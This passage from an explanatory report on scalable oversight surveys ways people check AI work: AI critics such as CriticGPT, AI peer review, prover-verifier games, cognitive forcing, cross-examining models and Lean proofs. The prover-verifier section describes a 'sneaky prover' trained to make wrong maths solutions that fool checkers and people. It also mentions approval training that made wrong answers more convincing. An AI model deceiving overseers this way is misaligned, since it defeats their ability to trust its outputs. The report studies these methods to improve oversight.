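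The same trade-off appears when programmers review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. They paid programmers to hide bugs in ChatGPT's answers and rate critiques of the altered code, then trained the model to write critiques that would be rated highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than experienced reviewers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, but it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. People who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They made fewer false or trivial criticisms than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone.

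A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by choosing how strongly to favour long critiques, but they did not know which setting would help people most. They also tested mostly short pieces of code, where a bug is easier to point to than in a large program.

The critic also found problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of the supposedly flawless examples that poorly. The 24% covers only examples the critic flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading the critique helped reviewers. Some reviewers may also have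 believed the critique too readily.

More recent AI reviewers still miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People also find omissions harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, so an AI critic may be weak where a human reader most needs help. Litvak did not measure false alarms or test whether people judged papers better with the reviews.

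In comparisons with human reviewers, AI reviewers have raised more false alarms. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) tested how well people and chatbots find problems in software designs. Of the problems the chatbots reported, 17% to 18% were false, compared with 0% to 14% for individual human inspectors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a trial at a large AI conference, survey respondents said the AI's reviews caught technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed but also contained factual errors and misreadings.

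A false alarm does little harm if people can easily check it. Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) preferred an AI that marked too strictly to one that was too lenient, because they found it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to spot something the AI had missed.

Checking gets harder when the work is difficult and real errors are rare. In an invented example, an AI gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to four of the five wrong answers and 19 of the right ones. The overseer then has 23 objections to check, of which four are sound. An expert who can evaluate each objection will catch most of the errors, but someone who can't will either reject 19 good answers or learn to ignore the critic.

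### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can train an AI to write reasoning that is easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Zhu and colleagues cite prover-verifier games as an example of training whose benefits carry over to human readers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used such a game to train language models on school maths problems.

A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Both roles are rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct, but the helpful prover's solutions must actually be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones it rated as correct, and the cycle repeats. The helpful prover should learn to write solutions that even a weak checker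 can follow, while the sneaky prover's solutions show which errors the verifier misses.

As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, and its benefit depends on which role the model plays when it is used.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax. A developer could try to avoid this by letting the more accurate model solve the problem and training another model to rewrite its solution. But then the reader would see a post-hoc explanation, which might hide a mistake in the original.

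The game rewards the helpful prover only if its answer is right, unlike the training on human approval that made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The game therefore requires problems with known answers, which are common in school maths but scarce in the fields where people most need help with oversight.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing changes when and how people see an AI's advice, to stop them from accepting it without thinking. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on a task about choosing healthier ingredients. People had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait for it to appear.

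People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing designs than with ordinary explanations, but they disliked the designs that most reduced overreliance. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. Products that use cognitive forcing will therefore take more of their users' time and probably annoy them.

People who accept less wrong advice could be better at telling good advice from bad or just more suspicious of all advice, and the evidence favours the second explanation. Zhu and colleagues summarise research showing that cognitive forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without making people's reliance more appropriate. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which people accepted less bad advice from language models but were no better overall at deciding when to follow it. Similarly, in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues,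 deciding first made physicians less deferential to the AI but not clearly more accurate.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile when missing an error would do serious harm. But cognitive forcing gives people no new information about the answer. Making someone wait 30 seconds, for example, won't help them evaluate a page of calculus they don't understand.

### Letting people question the AI

A Go player who doubts an engine's move can try another and see what happens. The nearest equivalent with a language model is to ask it questions. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people chose between two answers to questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an early ChatGPT model for as long as they liked. The model was right on three of each person's four questions, and people knew it was usually but not always right.

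People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking with the model. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. The published figures imply that they accepted about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.6. They spent around seven minutes on each question and were advised how to cross-examine the model.

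In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it said. The recommended tactics included asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, and presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, where the model can't just defend what it has already said.

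Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. They moved less towards the model's answer, and this didn't clearly depend on whether the answer was right. As with cognitive forcing, the extra material may mostly have made people more cautious. Their stated probabilities were also slightly less accurate than the other participants'.

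In an earlier, more optimistic study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The paper suggests that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations made people less accurate.

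Letting judges ask questions hasn't helped much in other experiments either. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished debate. Judges in the COVID-19 and science experiments could question a single consultant but did not become more accurate.

A Go engine searches the new position when a player tries a move, but a language model can answer a question with another plausible argument, as researchers had told it to do in the consultancy experiments. Questions are more useful when something outside the conversation limits the reply, such as a verified quotation or the output of a program the overseer can run. Outside evidence doesn't always help, however. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

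### Proofs that software checks

In mathematics, software can do all the checking. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program with a formal language for stating theorems and writing proofs. The AI writes a proof in that language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result, and the kernel checks a million-line proof as thoroughly as a ten-line one.

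The overseer no longer needs to follow the argument, but still has to check that the theorem matches their question. For the integral from the entrance exam, the theorem would be that the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 equals π²/4 − 2. The overseer would compare the function, the limits and the answer with the original question. They would also check which axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list, because an AI could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

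Reading the statement can be harder than it looks, because formal definitions sometimes differ from ordinary ones. The area under the curve 1/x from 0 to 1 is infinite, but Lean's main mathematical library gives that integral the value 0, as it does for any integral that doesn't exist. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that the integral is 0, and the result would mislead anyone who didn't know the convention. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

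The other drawback is that someone has to translate the problem into formal language. This is practical for much of mathematics and for some properties of software, such as whether a sorting program always returns a sorted list. But it isn't practical for a diagnosis or a hiring decision, which depends on evidence and judgement that nobody can reduce to axioms.

Even for a simple practical question, the kernel can't detect that a theorem leaves out something important. In the clinic vaccine example, an AI could prove that 390 doses are enough for 36 people a day over ten working days. The kernel would reject the slip that made 36 × 5 equal 190, and accept a corrected proof that the clinic needs 360 doses. The clinic would still run out on the last day, because the theorem leaves out the doses that staff throw away each evening. The overseer would have to notice that omission.
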